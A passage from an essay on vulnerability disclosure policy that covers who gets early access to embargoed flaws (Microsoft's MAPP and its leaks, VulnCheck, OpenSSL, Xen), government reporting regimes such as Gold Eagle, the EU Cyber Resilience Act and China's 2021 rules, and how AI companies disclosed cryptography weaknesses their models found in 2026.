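OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's first statement, in which it said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled such information "outside established company procedures". OpenAI denies firing them for raising safety concerns. Some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app that OpenAI had not approved for this work, but a spokeswoman said this wasn't the only reason for the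 firings. OpenAI may be unable to explain the case fully in public without revealing more of the information it wants to protect.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says he was told verbally that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and that he first removed company secrets from it.

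Wang says OpenAI told her it had dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access to the email, and later opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's treatment of other employees made it reasonable to suspect a pretext until the company showed otherwise. But he did not claim to know whether the dismissals were justified, and he accepted that OpenAI might have good reasons that it would find hard to share. The company's history doesn't establish what these three employees did, so outsiders would need to see the messages and the policies to decide which account is right.

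The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers suggests that employees need clear instructions before an evaluator arrives. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers asked the company to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who is unsure of the rules might tell an evaluator too much or withhold a flaw that the evaluator was hired to look for.

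A written rule could name the people an employee may contact, the approved channels and the subjects that require permission. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. Such a rule is clear to employees, but if a flaw arises from the architecture, the evaluator may not be able to understand it or check the repair without information that staff aren't allowed to share.

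## Should companies with a commercial interest have access?

Evaluators don't sell competing models, but most other recipients of an embargoed finding have something to sell. Microsoft sells Windows, Red Hat sells a Linux system, and Anthropic sells access to the models that find flaws. Barring everyone who could profit from early knowledge would exclude the companies that write and distribute the patches.

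The Xen Project maintains a hypervisor, software that lets one physical machine run separate virtual machines for many customers. Its public pre-disclosure list has 75 entries, most of them businesses. Whoever writes an access rule therefore has to consider what a company would do with the finding.

### Four kinds of commercial interest

When a company's product contains the flaw, its commercial interest coincides with its need to know, because repairing the flaw benefits both the company and its users.

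Early access for a company that wants to protect its paying customers is harder to judge, because it can be unfair to competitors, as CERT/CC warned. The company's case for access depends largely on how many people it can protect before publication.

Some companies want access for publicity, since being the first to announce a defence attracts attention and customers. But nobody needs unpublished details to write an advertisement, and it would be just as true after the embargo. Being first can also backfire, and Chainguard, a software supplier, drew criticism for its early release during the PHP embargo of October 2026.

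A company qualifies to learn about an unrepaired flaw in a competitor's product when the flaw probably affects its own product too, because it then has something to repair. Competitors often make similar products, and Xen Project tries to tell the makers of competing hypervisors when the same flaw probably affects them. Wanting to win over a competitor's customers is not a reason for access.

One company can have all four interests at once. A cloud provider that receives a finding to repair its own service also learns that its competitors are vulnerable, and it still has that knowledge when its sales staff ask why customers should switch.

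### How security companies use early details

Microsoft started the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) in 2008 to give security companies advance details of flaws in its products. Microsoft releases most of its security updates on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday. Attackers study each update to work out what it fixed, then attack machines that don't have it yet. Van Horenbeeck (2012), whose team managed the programme, explained that makers of antivirus software and intrusion prevention systems (which block attacks in network traffic) had to study the same updates and were racing the attackers.

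MAPP gave these companies a head start. Members received a technical description of each flaw, steps for checking whether a file or network message would trigger it, and signs an attack might leave behind. They also received a harmless sample file containing the condition that sets off the flaw. Their engineers could use this material to write a detection rule, usually called a signature, and test it on the sample.

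Van Horenbeeck reported that signatures used to appear hours or days after an update, but with MAPP they were usually ready when the update came out. The programme therefore saves hours or days while attackers are studying the patch. Companies that delay updates to test them with their own software gain more, because the signature protects them in the meantime. In 2010, many security companies had no effective way to examine the type of document affected by a flaw in Microsoft Office, so Microsoft built a tool for them.

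Members can't use every finding equally well. Van Horenbeeck acknowledged that network products often struggle to recognise malicious Office documents, while antivirus software on a computer is often poorly suited to stopping attacks that arrive over the network. Under a strict need-to-know rule, each finding would go only to companies whose products can detect the kind of attack it enables.

A signature can also reveal the flaw, because it has to specify what makes a file malicious, such as a value above a certain limit. Anyone who extracts the signature from the product can read this. Microsoft therefore didn't let members release their protections before the update. A hosting company that keeps its rules on its own servers exposes less, though attackers may still notice which requests it blocks.

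### VulnCheck's customers

VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, allows itself to inform customers much earlier. Its disclosure policy, revised on 6 March 2026, gives a vendor 120 days to fix a reported flaw or publish an advisory. During that time, VulnCheck may give its customers "vulnerability details" so that they can defend themselves before a patch exists.

As written, the policy would let VulnCheck inform customers who don't run the affected product, while a hospital that depends on the product but isn't a customer has to wait. The policy also doesn't limit the details customers may receive, require the vendor's consent or mention any duty of confidentiality, although VulnCheck's contracts may include one.

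VulnCheck could reasonably reply that customers' fees help pay for its research, and that without this research some flaws might be known only to attackers. That is a good reason to let the company earn money from its work, but a weaker reason to make people's ability to protect themselves depend on payment.

Selling early access also gives a company an incentive to prefer long embargoes. VulnCheck limits this incentive by refusing all deadline extensions and ending the embargo once any patch is published. If it determines that attackers are already using a flaw, it shortens the deadline to seven days. Even so, a paying customer could have almost four months' notice, compared with the 14 days allowed on the linux-distros list.

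### Microsoft's programme and its leaks

Microsoft has changed the length of MAPP's head start several times. Members originally received details 24 hours before Patch Tuesday. In 2013 Microsoft extended this to three business days so that they could prepare and test signatures, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Extends MAPP To Incident Responders* (2013). By July 2025 some members were getting two weeks, as Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?* reported. The programme now has four levels:

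| Level | Notice before Patch Tuesday | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Companies legally required to report flaws to others |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Companies without such a duty |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced members that share data on threats |
| Validate | Not published | Invited companies that test Microsoft's guidance |

Microsoft's summary of the levels puts all new members in Entry, but its fuller description puts those without a reporting duty in Entry+.

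Members must sign a non-disclosure agreement and sell security products or services that actively protect Microsoft's customers. They must write their own attack signatures, and products that detect attacks without blocking them don't qualify. Members also report to Microsoft 30 days after each Patch Tuesday on which flaws they protected customers against. These reports are a sensible way to check need, because a company that never uses the details to protect customers can lose its place.

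#### The 2012 leak

On 13 March 2012 Microsoft released an update for a flaw in Remote Desktop, which lets people control a Windows computer over a network. Two days later it learned that someone had published code that could crash unpatched machines. The code appeared to match what Microsoft had given MAPP members, according to *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (Wee, 2012).

In May Microsoft announced that one member, the Chinese network security company Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken its non-disclosure agreement. Wee (2012) added in *MAPP Update* that Microsoft had expelled the company and strengthened its controls.

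Microsoft concluded that DPTech broke the agreement. But Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak* noted that Microsoft wouldn't explain how it had identified DPTech or what DPTech had done, so outsiders couldn't tell whether DPTech leaked the material deliberately or lost control of it. The patch was already available when Microsoft learned of the public code, so the known harm fell on users who hadn't yet installed it.

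#### Suspicions in 2021 and 2025

In 2021 Microsoft investigated whether a MAPP leak had contributed to a large wave of attacks on Exchange, its email server. Security Conversations' *Microsoft should suspend (then rethink) MAPP* (2021) urged Microsoft to suspend MAPP's two highest levels, particularly Validate, which gave some members exploit code before users had a patch. Ben Hawkes of Google Project Zero thought the programme by then helped attackers more than defenders. The US government had also just sanctioned a longstanding member, Positive Technologies, for allegedly helping Russian intelligence with hacking, and Microsoft removed it from the public list of partners. The sanctions raised doubts about the company's loyalties but didn't show that it had leaked anything from MAPP.

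The next inquiry concerned SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. In May 2025 Dinh Ho Anh Khoa demonstrated an attack on it at Pwn2Own, a hacking competition run by the security company Trend Micro. According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, Dustin Childs of Trend Micro said MAPP members were notified of the flaw on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Attacks had begun by 7 July. Microsoft released a patch the next day, but hackers got around it, ProPublica reported.

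Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) attributed attacks to two groups working for the Chinese state and a third group based in China. Childs was struck that the attackers could bypass a patch Microsoft hadn't yet released, and Slashdot quoted him as saying, "A leak happened here somewhere."

The attacks began so soon after the notices that a leak is plausible, but the timing doesn't show that a MAPP member was the source. People at Microsoft and Trend Micro also knew about the flaw, and the attackers might have discovered it themselves. In 2012, by contrast, Microsoft named a company and announced a breach.

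#### The later limits

In July 2025 Microsoft restricted members in "countries where they’re required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", a spokesman told Bloomberg Law (*Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that these members, which include Chinese companies, now receive a written description instead of proof-of-concept code.

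FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington research institute, took the decision as apparent confirmation that the Chinese government was passing MAPP details to hackers. That reads too much into a precaution, because Microsoft could sensibly reduce a risk without knowing that anyone had abused the programme, and the new limit applies to every member with a reporting duty, whatever its record.

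Another reason for caution is that some security companies work for attackers as well as defenders. Mei Danowski, who studies China's security industry, thought it reasonable for Microsoft to have admitted VenusTech and NSFOCUS, two long-established Chinese companies, if they weren't under sanctions. But other experts in The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) distinguished companies that only defend their clients from those that also take part in hacking operations.

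Microsoft deals with this conflict by excluding any company that makes or sells tools for attacking networks. This includes tools for penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to try to break into its systems. The rule shuts out some honest businesses, but a company's products are much easier to check than its intentions.

### OpenSSL and paying customers

Security companies in MAPP don't pay for vulnerability details, but OpenSSL had to decide whether companies that gave it money should receive findings early. In *Early access to security issues for support customers?* (2018), the project considered ISC, an organisation that maintains internet software and sells support contracts with early access to vulnerabilities. ISC's arrangement had caused problems and public concern. To offer early access, OpenSSL would also have had to abandon a principle in its security policy, and it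 worried about the work of vetting companies and managing confidentiality agreements.

Two years later the project's management committee voted to allow it. OpenSSL explained that many companies wanted advance notice, and that it could use its commercial relationships to choose a few that could help test a fix. Its paid staff were already spending time with these companies. Only Premium Support customers qualified, so a cheaper support contract or a donation wasn't enough. OpenSSL promised to notify these customers on the same terms and at the same time as everyone else on the list.

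This is a defensible way to find testers, but a company that pays for support isn't necessarily a good tester. A volunteer project with an unusual system might find more problems in a patch than a large customer with an ordinary system. OpenSSL can remove recipients that "over time do not add value", and it should apply this test as strictly to paying customers as to others.

The privilege has also become more valuable. In 2020 OpenSSL gave seven days' notice or less, and only for High and Critical flaws. It now usually gives two weeks and includes Moderate flaws. The current policy refers to organisations with "a commercial relationship" and no longer includes the limit to Premium Support or the promise of equal timing. OpenSSL may still follow both in practice, but it could easily restore them to the policy.

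### Xen and the cloud companies

Hosting companies have a better claim to access under Xen's rules than they would for a flaw in a web library. Their customers can't patch the hypervisor underneath their virtual machines, so the hosting company has to do it.

Xen originally gave only large providers access to embargoed findings. The problem with this rule became public after a flaw was reported on 9 April 2012 that could also affect other operating systems. The security team planned to publish the flaw on 1 May. Writing for the team, Jackson (2012) described what happened next in *Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217*.

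A few days before the deadline, a member of Xen's pre-disclosure list asked the security team for more time, and the team refused. The member then sought support from other members, sometimes exaggerating how much support it had, and pressured the employers of some people on the security team. It then contacted the employer of the person who had discovered the flaw. About 13 hours before publication, the discoverer asked for a delay on the member's behalf. Xen's rules gave the discoverer control of the date, so the team agreed. Publication slipped by six weeks, to 12 June.

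During the extension, people outside the list began asking the team about a problem they had heard of. Some members had their fixes ready on time and had to hold them back. The team had also turned away a public cloud provider that appeared too small for the list.

In Xen Project's *Security vulnerabilities*, Jackson, writing in a personal capacity, blamed large companies for keeping most users exposed while their slow update processes caught up. The delay had one benefit, because the team discovered in May that its original patch was incomplete and replaced it. But nobody knew about the flaw in the patch when the member asked for more time, and the team could have issued a second patch.

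#### The dispute over membership

George Dunlap, a Xen developer at Citrix, objected in the discussion that followed to letting list members vote on the date. He argued that a longer embargo helps the few companies on the list and hurts everyone else, so members could too easily vote for their own convenience. He thought the arrangement favoured large companies and might even break competition law. He would let members decide only if they were all software providers, with hosting companies excluded. Jan Beulich of SUSE would have let hosting companies observe, but didn't want anyone to install fixes before publication. Ian Campbell argued that members already had the privilege of early information and shouldn't also control the timetable.

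Xen then asked its community to rate four options. According to Xen Project's *Disclosure process poll results*, 33 people responded.

| Who would hear before publication | Excellent or happy | Unhappy or terrible |
|---|---|---|
| Only people helping to write the fix | 8 | 23 |
| Software vendors | 14 | 18 |
| Software vendors and a strict subset of users | 15 | 17 |
| Software vendors and a wide set of users | 20 | 13 |

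Large hosting companies were the main supporters of the strict subset, which could have kept them on the list and their smaller competitors off it. The poll was small and the voters chose to take part, so it is weak evidence of what users in general considered fair, but it did show the project which option its own community could accept.

Xen adopted the wide version in 2013. In Xen Project's *Security disclosure process discussion update*, "Large hosting providers" became "Public hosting providers", and software vendors no longer needed to be "widely-deployed". Any company offering a genuine hosting service to the public could now apply. Organisations that run Xen only for themselves still need about 300,000 virtual machines to qualify.

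Wider membership also caused problems. Xen added 27 organisations to the list between 26 September and 1 October 2014, including Alibaba and several small hosting companies, around the time the press was covering another serious Xen flaw. The security team had to hastily organise how it handled applications during the embargo, according to Xen Project's *Security policy ambiguities* (2014). The rush suggests that some companies apply only after hearing that an embargoed flaw exists, when there is least time to check them.

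#### The current rules

| Question | OpenSSL | Xen |
|---|---|---|
| Who may receive findings? | Operating system producers, some derived projects and organisations with a commercial relationship | Public hosting providers, very large users, vendors of Xen-based systems and operating system distributors |
| How much notice do they usually get? | Two weeks | Two working weeks |
| Can a company qualify by paying the project? | Yes, at OpenSSL's discretion | No |
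| May recipients install the fix early? | Not addressed | Usually, with permission |

Xen gives its security team little discretion over applications. When the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI asked to join the predisclosure list so that it could warn other organisations, the team replied that monitoring and alerting fit none of the list's categories, according to Xen Project's *Follow-up on ANSSI request to join Xen predisclosure list* (2021). The team suggested that some of the organisations ANSSI served might qualify on their own. The decision was strict, but a small hosting company can trust such a rule more easily than one that makes exceptions for important applicants.

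A provider on the list can usually protect its customers before publication. Xen Project made this explicit in 2015 and forbids installing a patch early only when a visible change in the system could help someone rediscover the flaw. Providers may tell customers that an issue exists and give them its Xen advisory number and planned publication date, but may not share the patch, even in compiled form.

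In January 2026, Xen Project also gave its security team the decision on any change to the disclosure date after the list has received a finding, so list members have no reason to pressure the discoverer. The new rule came more than 13 years after the dispute that showed why it was needed.

### Reach and speed against fairness and leaks

Commercial companies can protect people whom a maintainer can't reach. A hosting provider can patch Xen for thousands of customers who have never heard of it, and an antivirus maker's software is already on the machines it needs to defend. Withholding findings from both would treat all companies equally, but its main effect would be to leave more people exposed. The same argument supports early access for Anthropic's Glasswing partners.

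Customers of companies without early access remain at risk, and may not know that another provider has already protected its own customers. Admitting every genuine provider, as Xen does, is fairer but makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking, which is CERT/CC's illustrative figure, the risk is about 2% for a list of 20 organisations and about 7% for Xen's list. The higher risk seems acceptable for flaws that only hosting companies can repair on their own machines, but not for flaws that they could do nothing about until publication.

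Giving all recipients notice at the same time prevents one from gaining an advantage over another, but it doesn't help a company that isn't on the list. Microsoft has moved away from equal timing. A security company with five days to write a signature is more likely to be ready on Patch Tuesday than a competitor with six hours. Microsoft can justify the difference by pointing to members' records and legal duties, but the difference still affects which products look better. The security specialist Katie Moussouris suggested in 2021 that MAPP return to 24 hours' notice. This would leave less time for a leak, but some signatures would be late or badly tested.

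Recipients can also agree to release their protections at the same time, as Microsoft required of MAPP members in 2012. This is fair to competitors and keeps signatures out of attackers' hands. But it stops a hosting company from using a defence that is ready, so it suits products shipped to customers better than protections a company runs privately.

Limiting what each company receives is a more precise remedy. A hosting company needs the Xen patch it will install, but can usually manage without working attack code. A company writing a detection signature needs to know what triggers the vulnerability, and a sample file helps it avoid blocking harmless documents. Microsoft's decision to withhold proof-of-concept code from some members therefore makes their signatures harder to test. It also leaves some risk, since a skilled reader may be able to work out an attack from a good written description.

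A ban on using early access in marketing would deal with publicity directly. Neither OpenSSL's nor Xen's current policy contains one, and Microsoft lets companies advertise their MAPP membership, although the details they receive are confidential. A useful ban would stop a recipient from advertising, even after publication, that its customers were safe while a competitor's were not. Violations would be easy to spot because advertisements are public. The company would still keep any customers who noticed that it had repaired its systems first, so the ban should accompany open membership criteria and equal timing. The ban needn't stop researchers from taking credit for their discoveries once the embargo ends, since credit is often their only reward.

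## What happens when governments claim access?

The Xen Project could turn down the French cybersecurity agency because the agency had only asked to join its list. But a government can also pass a law requiring companies to report flaws, and a private embargo can't override that law.

A government often has a legitimate need to know about a flaw, because it must defend its own tax offices and military networks and can warn power stations and hospitals about an attack they could block. But the same government may regulate the company that reports the flaw, and use the report as evidence that the company neglected security. Its intelligence agencies may also want to exploit the flaw, because they break into foreign computers through flaws the manufacturer doesn't know about.

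The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American government systems and spies on foreign ones. In 2017 former officials told *The Washington Post* that the agency had used one flaw in Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft about it. By then someone had stolen the NSA's attack code. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry attack used the stolen code against unpatched computers, including many in British hospitals.

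Through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, several US government agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The NSA provides the secretariat. If a company tells the maintainer and the government on the same day, the agencies have little to decide, since a patch will follow anyway. They have more to gain from a flaw that nobody can repair for months.

A non-disclosure agreement generally can't oblige a company to break the law, so participants should ask a company joining the embargo about its reporting duties before sharing findings with it. They can notify a company that has such a duty after the others, as CERT/CC recommends for parties known to pass findings to an adversary, but that company's customers then get their fix later too.

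### Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse

Gold Eagle is a US government clearinghouse for software flaws discovered by AI systems. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, and the White House announced the launch on 14 July, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The order told the Treasury Secretary to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, according to the text quoted in Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage the clearinghouse, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The NSA is part of the Department of War, so one of the departments managing Gold Eagle includes an agency that might want to exploit the flaws reported to it.

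AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure may voluntarily submit flaws that AI has found to Gold Eagle, along with information about how to repair them. Gold Eagle's staff check the reports, merge duplicates and decide which are urgent. The White House (2026) also wants to reduce duplicate scanning, in which several companies search the same code. This could save maintainers a lot of work, given how many reports they already receive from Anthropic alone. Companies report attacks in progress through other channels.

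Findings reach maintainers through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform run by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC. Anyone can submit a report there. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* explains that reporters may stay anonymous, or give contact details if they want to join the discussion with the vendor. VINCE refers reports to Gold Eagle for sorting, and Gold Eagle uses VINCE to disclose the ones it has confirmed. Maintainers who have worked with CERT/CC should find the process familiar. CISA still directs traditional vulnerability reports to VINCE.

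Gold Eagle is intended for a much wider audience than maintainers. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists software vendors, system operators, federal agencies and critical infrastructure among those who should receive confirmed information faster. Operators who only need to disconnect a machine don't need the proof of concept.

The government launched Gold Eagle before explaining who would receive which findings. By 29 July it had still not issued guidance on confidentiality, data sharing or how officials would set priorities, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The firm warned companies to consider whether regulators might use what they submitted. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, promised "secure sharing" through the platform, The Record reported, but a secure channel protects a finding only in transit, whoever receives it. Steptoe adds that VINCE publicly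 posts flaws and suggested fixes. Presumably it does so after the vendor has had time to respond, since private coordination would otherwise be pointless.

The main legal protection for companies probably comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields them from some lawsuits and regulatory action when they share information about threats. A senior official told The Record that the Act made Gold Eagle possible. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, and Wiley's lawyers weren't sure that it covered everything Gold Eagle does. They suggested that contracts could fill the gaps. A company should get such terms in writing before it submits working attack code. The maintainer needs protection too, because shielding the company that submits a report doesn't stop the details from spreading before the maintainer has a patch.

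It is also hard to say how voluntary participation is when the government can stop a company's products. The Record reported that, the month before the launch, the administration forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline over security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later. Anthropic may well want to share its findings anyway, but it also has a reason to keep officials happy.

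### Reporting duties in Europe and China

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. It generally excludes stand-alone online services, so it may not cover a flaw in a chatbot that people use only through a website. The reporting duties in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026.

A manufacturer must report a flaw in its product once it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. An unexploited flaw that Claude finds and reports privately doesn't trigger this duty, and neither does a researcher's good-faith test. Most embargoes can therefore end without any report to a government.

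Once the manufacturer learns of an attack, it has 24 hours to send an early warning. Within 72 hours it must describe the general nature of the flaw and any precautions users can take. It must send a final report, with the flaw's severity and details of the fix, within 14 days after a fix or other defence becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Breaking these rules can cost it €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

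The reports go to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Normally the national team promptly passes them to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is on sale. Under Article 16 it may delay this for as long as strictly necessary on cybersecurity grounds, for example because the flaw is under coordinated disclosure. The manufacturer can ask for a delay, but the national team decides. In particularly exceptional cases, such as when spreading the details would create an imminent high risk, even ENISA receives only general information at first. The manufacturer cannot postpone its own report on any of these grounds.

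In October 2023, while the Act was still in draft, dozens of security specialists objected in an open letter that governments would hold a running list of unpatched flaws. They wanted lawmakers to ban agencies from using the reports for spying or attacks, and to require reports only after a fix was available. The final Act kept the 24-hour deadline. The EU's rule is a reasonable compromise. The list would attract spies and thieves, as the specialists warned, but attackers already have the flaws on it, and the first two reports needn't contain a proof of concept.

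China requires companies to report much earlier, whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw. Its *Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities of Network Products*, in force since 1 September 2021, give companies that supply network products in China two days to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The report must cover the affected versions, the technical characteristics and the likely harm, and the ministry passes it to the national emergency response team and a centre under the police ministry. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, in the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand* (2023), traced how reports can also reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

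Article 9 bars people who find flaws from giving unpublished details to organisations or individuals abroad, except the company or project that supplies the product. A researcher in Shanghai could tell OpenSSL's developers about a flaw in OpenSSL but couldn't ask CERT/CC to coordinate the case. People who find flaws also may not publish details before a patch is ready without consulting the supplier and the authorities, and they may not publish tools for exploiting the flaw at all.

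The Provisions only encourage finders to report to the government, but finders may still feel pressured to do so. In 2021, an Alibaba Cloud engineer found the flaw in Log4j and told the software's maintainers, as good practice requires. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry too, according to Chinese press reports cited by Reuters.

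| Question | Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 Provisions | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | Manufacturers of products sold in the EU | Suppliers of network products in China | Nobody |
| What triggers a report? | Reliable evidence of an attack | Learning of the flaw | The company's own choice |
| What is the first deadline? | 24 hours | Two days | None |
| Who hears first? | A national response team and ENISA | The industry ministry | The clearinghouse |
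| What limits further sharing? | The national team may delay it | Finders may tell nobody abroad except the supplier | Unsettled at the launch |

Suppose a Chinese manufacturer sells the same router in China and Germany, and on a Monday it learns of a flaw that an AI system has found. It must report the flaw to the Chinese ministry by Wednesday, but it doesn't have to report it to the EU until it has evidence of an attack, which might come weeks later or never. An American company that shares an embargoed finding with this manufacturer should assume that the Chinese government will have the details within two days, whatever the manufacturer has promised. Microsoft reasoned similarly when it cut back what it sends to security companies with such reporting duties.

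### Meltdown and Spectre: a government left out

Before China had this rule, Intel was criticized for telling Chinese companies, but not the US government, about serious processor flaws. In June 2017 Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about Spectre, and Intel soon also learned of Meltdown. Both flaws let a program read data that the processor should have kept from it. Fixing them took chip makers, operating system developers and cloud providers months. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018 but did so six days early, after outsiders worked out much of the problem from changes to Linux.

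Intel had by then told a small group of customers that included Lenovo and Alibaba, Robert McMillan and Liza Lin reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that month. The US Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news. Intel replied that it had meant to brief the government before the planned disclosure date. It later told members of Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws.

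Lenovo and Alibaba had a sound claim to access because Lenovo had to prepare updates for its computers and Alibaba had to protect customers who shared its machines. But Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, told the *Journal* it was almost certain that the Chinese government had learned of the flaws by monitoring the companies' communications. Alibaba called the idea baseless, and nobody has produced evidence for it. Under the 2021 Provisions, the government wouldn't need to monitor companies' communications, because Lenovo would probably have to report the flaws itself.

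The US government would have benefited from some warning. CERT/CC also had to react on the day of disclosure. It first told the public that only a new processor would completely remove the flaws, but soon changed its advice to installing updates. A few days' notice might have prevented the confusion, and CERT/CC could have prepared correct advice without receiving any attack code.

A few days is very different from seven months, though. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, said the NSA hadn't known about the flaws and that the government would never put a company like Intel at such risk to keep a flaw open. His assurance is hard to reconcile with the agency's years of silence about the Windows flaw. Intel's apparent plan to tell the government shortly before publication was sensible, but it depended on the secret lasting until the last week. Writing the government's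 briefing in advance and sending it at the first sign of a leak would have been safer.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

The government had no such complaint about Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and both companies told the US government. Cryptography keeps passwords, payments and messages private by relying on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. These weaknesses are in the mathematics, so maintainers can't remove them by correcting code, and users have to switch to a different method.

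*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google briefed the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models. They hadn't broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

#### The request for a pause

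The administration asked the companies to pause this work, and VandeHei couldn't establish whether all of them did. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which draws on the *Financial Times*, describes a narrower request for only tightly defined teams to do the research, in close coordination with the NSA. Perhaps the agency wanted a pause until such teams were in place. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

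The NSA's request went further than a need-to-know rule because it would have limited who could look for new findings and put an agency that breaks codes in charge of coordinating the search. But the NSA has the expertise to judge the results and is responsible for protecting the government's most sensitive systems, so leaving it out would have been foolish.

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is meant to resist future quantum computers as well.

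Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI followed with a joint statement on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and started adding safeguards to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They didn't announce a pause or mention that the NSA had asked for one. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check their assurance that they reported the weaknesses promptly.

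The case for withholding the methods is strong. An administrator replacing an old form of encryption needs to know which one to replace, what to use instead and how soon, but seeing the attack wouldn't help them install the replacement. The replacements are already published standards, and the companies say the new weaknesses don't affect them.

Outsiders are at a disadvantage on timing. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own migration deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. They know how close the attack is to being practical, while a hospital has to guess whether finishing by 2030 is soon enough. The companies' deadline is a useful hint, but a public estimate of when the attack will become practical would be better, and it needn't reveal how the attack works.

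#### Goldwasser's objection

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts that dangerous discoveries call for careful disclosure (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academics, particularly when people need time to prepare defences. But she objects to slowing the research, because cryptography became trustworthy through decades of experts openly trying to break it, and because mathematical discoveries won't stay inside one country or a handful of companies.

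The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. It's unclear which way this interest might bias her, since a new attack could hurt her company, but demand for better encryption could help it.

Goldwasser's argument is persuasive against a long pause. If researchers elsewhere are likely to find the same weaknesses, stopping work in America mainly deprives defenders of a warning. Her argument is weaker against a short pause to secure the companies' computers, because without one a thief could steal the results instead of having to discover them. It also doesn't settle how many people should do the research. A small, well-guarded team could keep looking for weaknesses, though without the wide scrutiny she values. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her approvingly in their statement, but unlike her, they have already decided who may see the findings.

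#### Who else can judge the restriction?

Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's NCSC, said publicly that the discovery was new and valid and that there was no immediate danger. HeadTopics calls this independent confirmation. The NCSC is independent of the companies, but it is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which works closely with the NSA and has the same mix of duties.

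The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a better candidate. Its 21 members are academic and industry researchers who serve in a personal capacity, and it advises on how to disclose a break and whom to tell. It has already reviewed other work by Anthropic, on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum standards. Anthropic gave its results to several members on 16 November and published them two weeks later. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explained that, against the current standards, the new attack needed vastly more computation than older ones. Readers could check that judgment against the papers.

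Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, considers CIRG's assessment the important part of the lattice story and wishes everyone had waited for it. But people can wait patiently only if they know somebody they trust is examining the problem. Nobody can make such an assessment of the withheld weaknesses, which are unrelated to the lattice papers.

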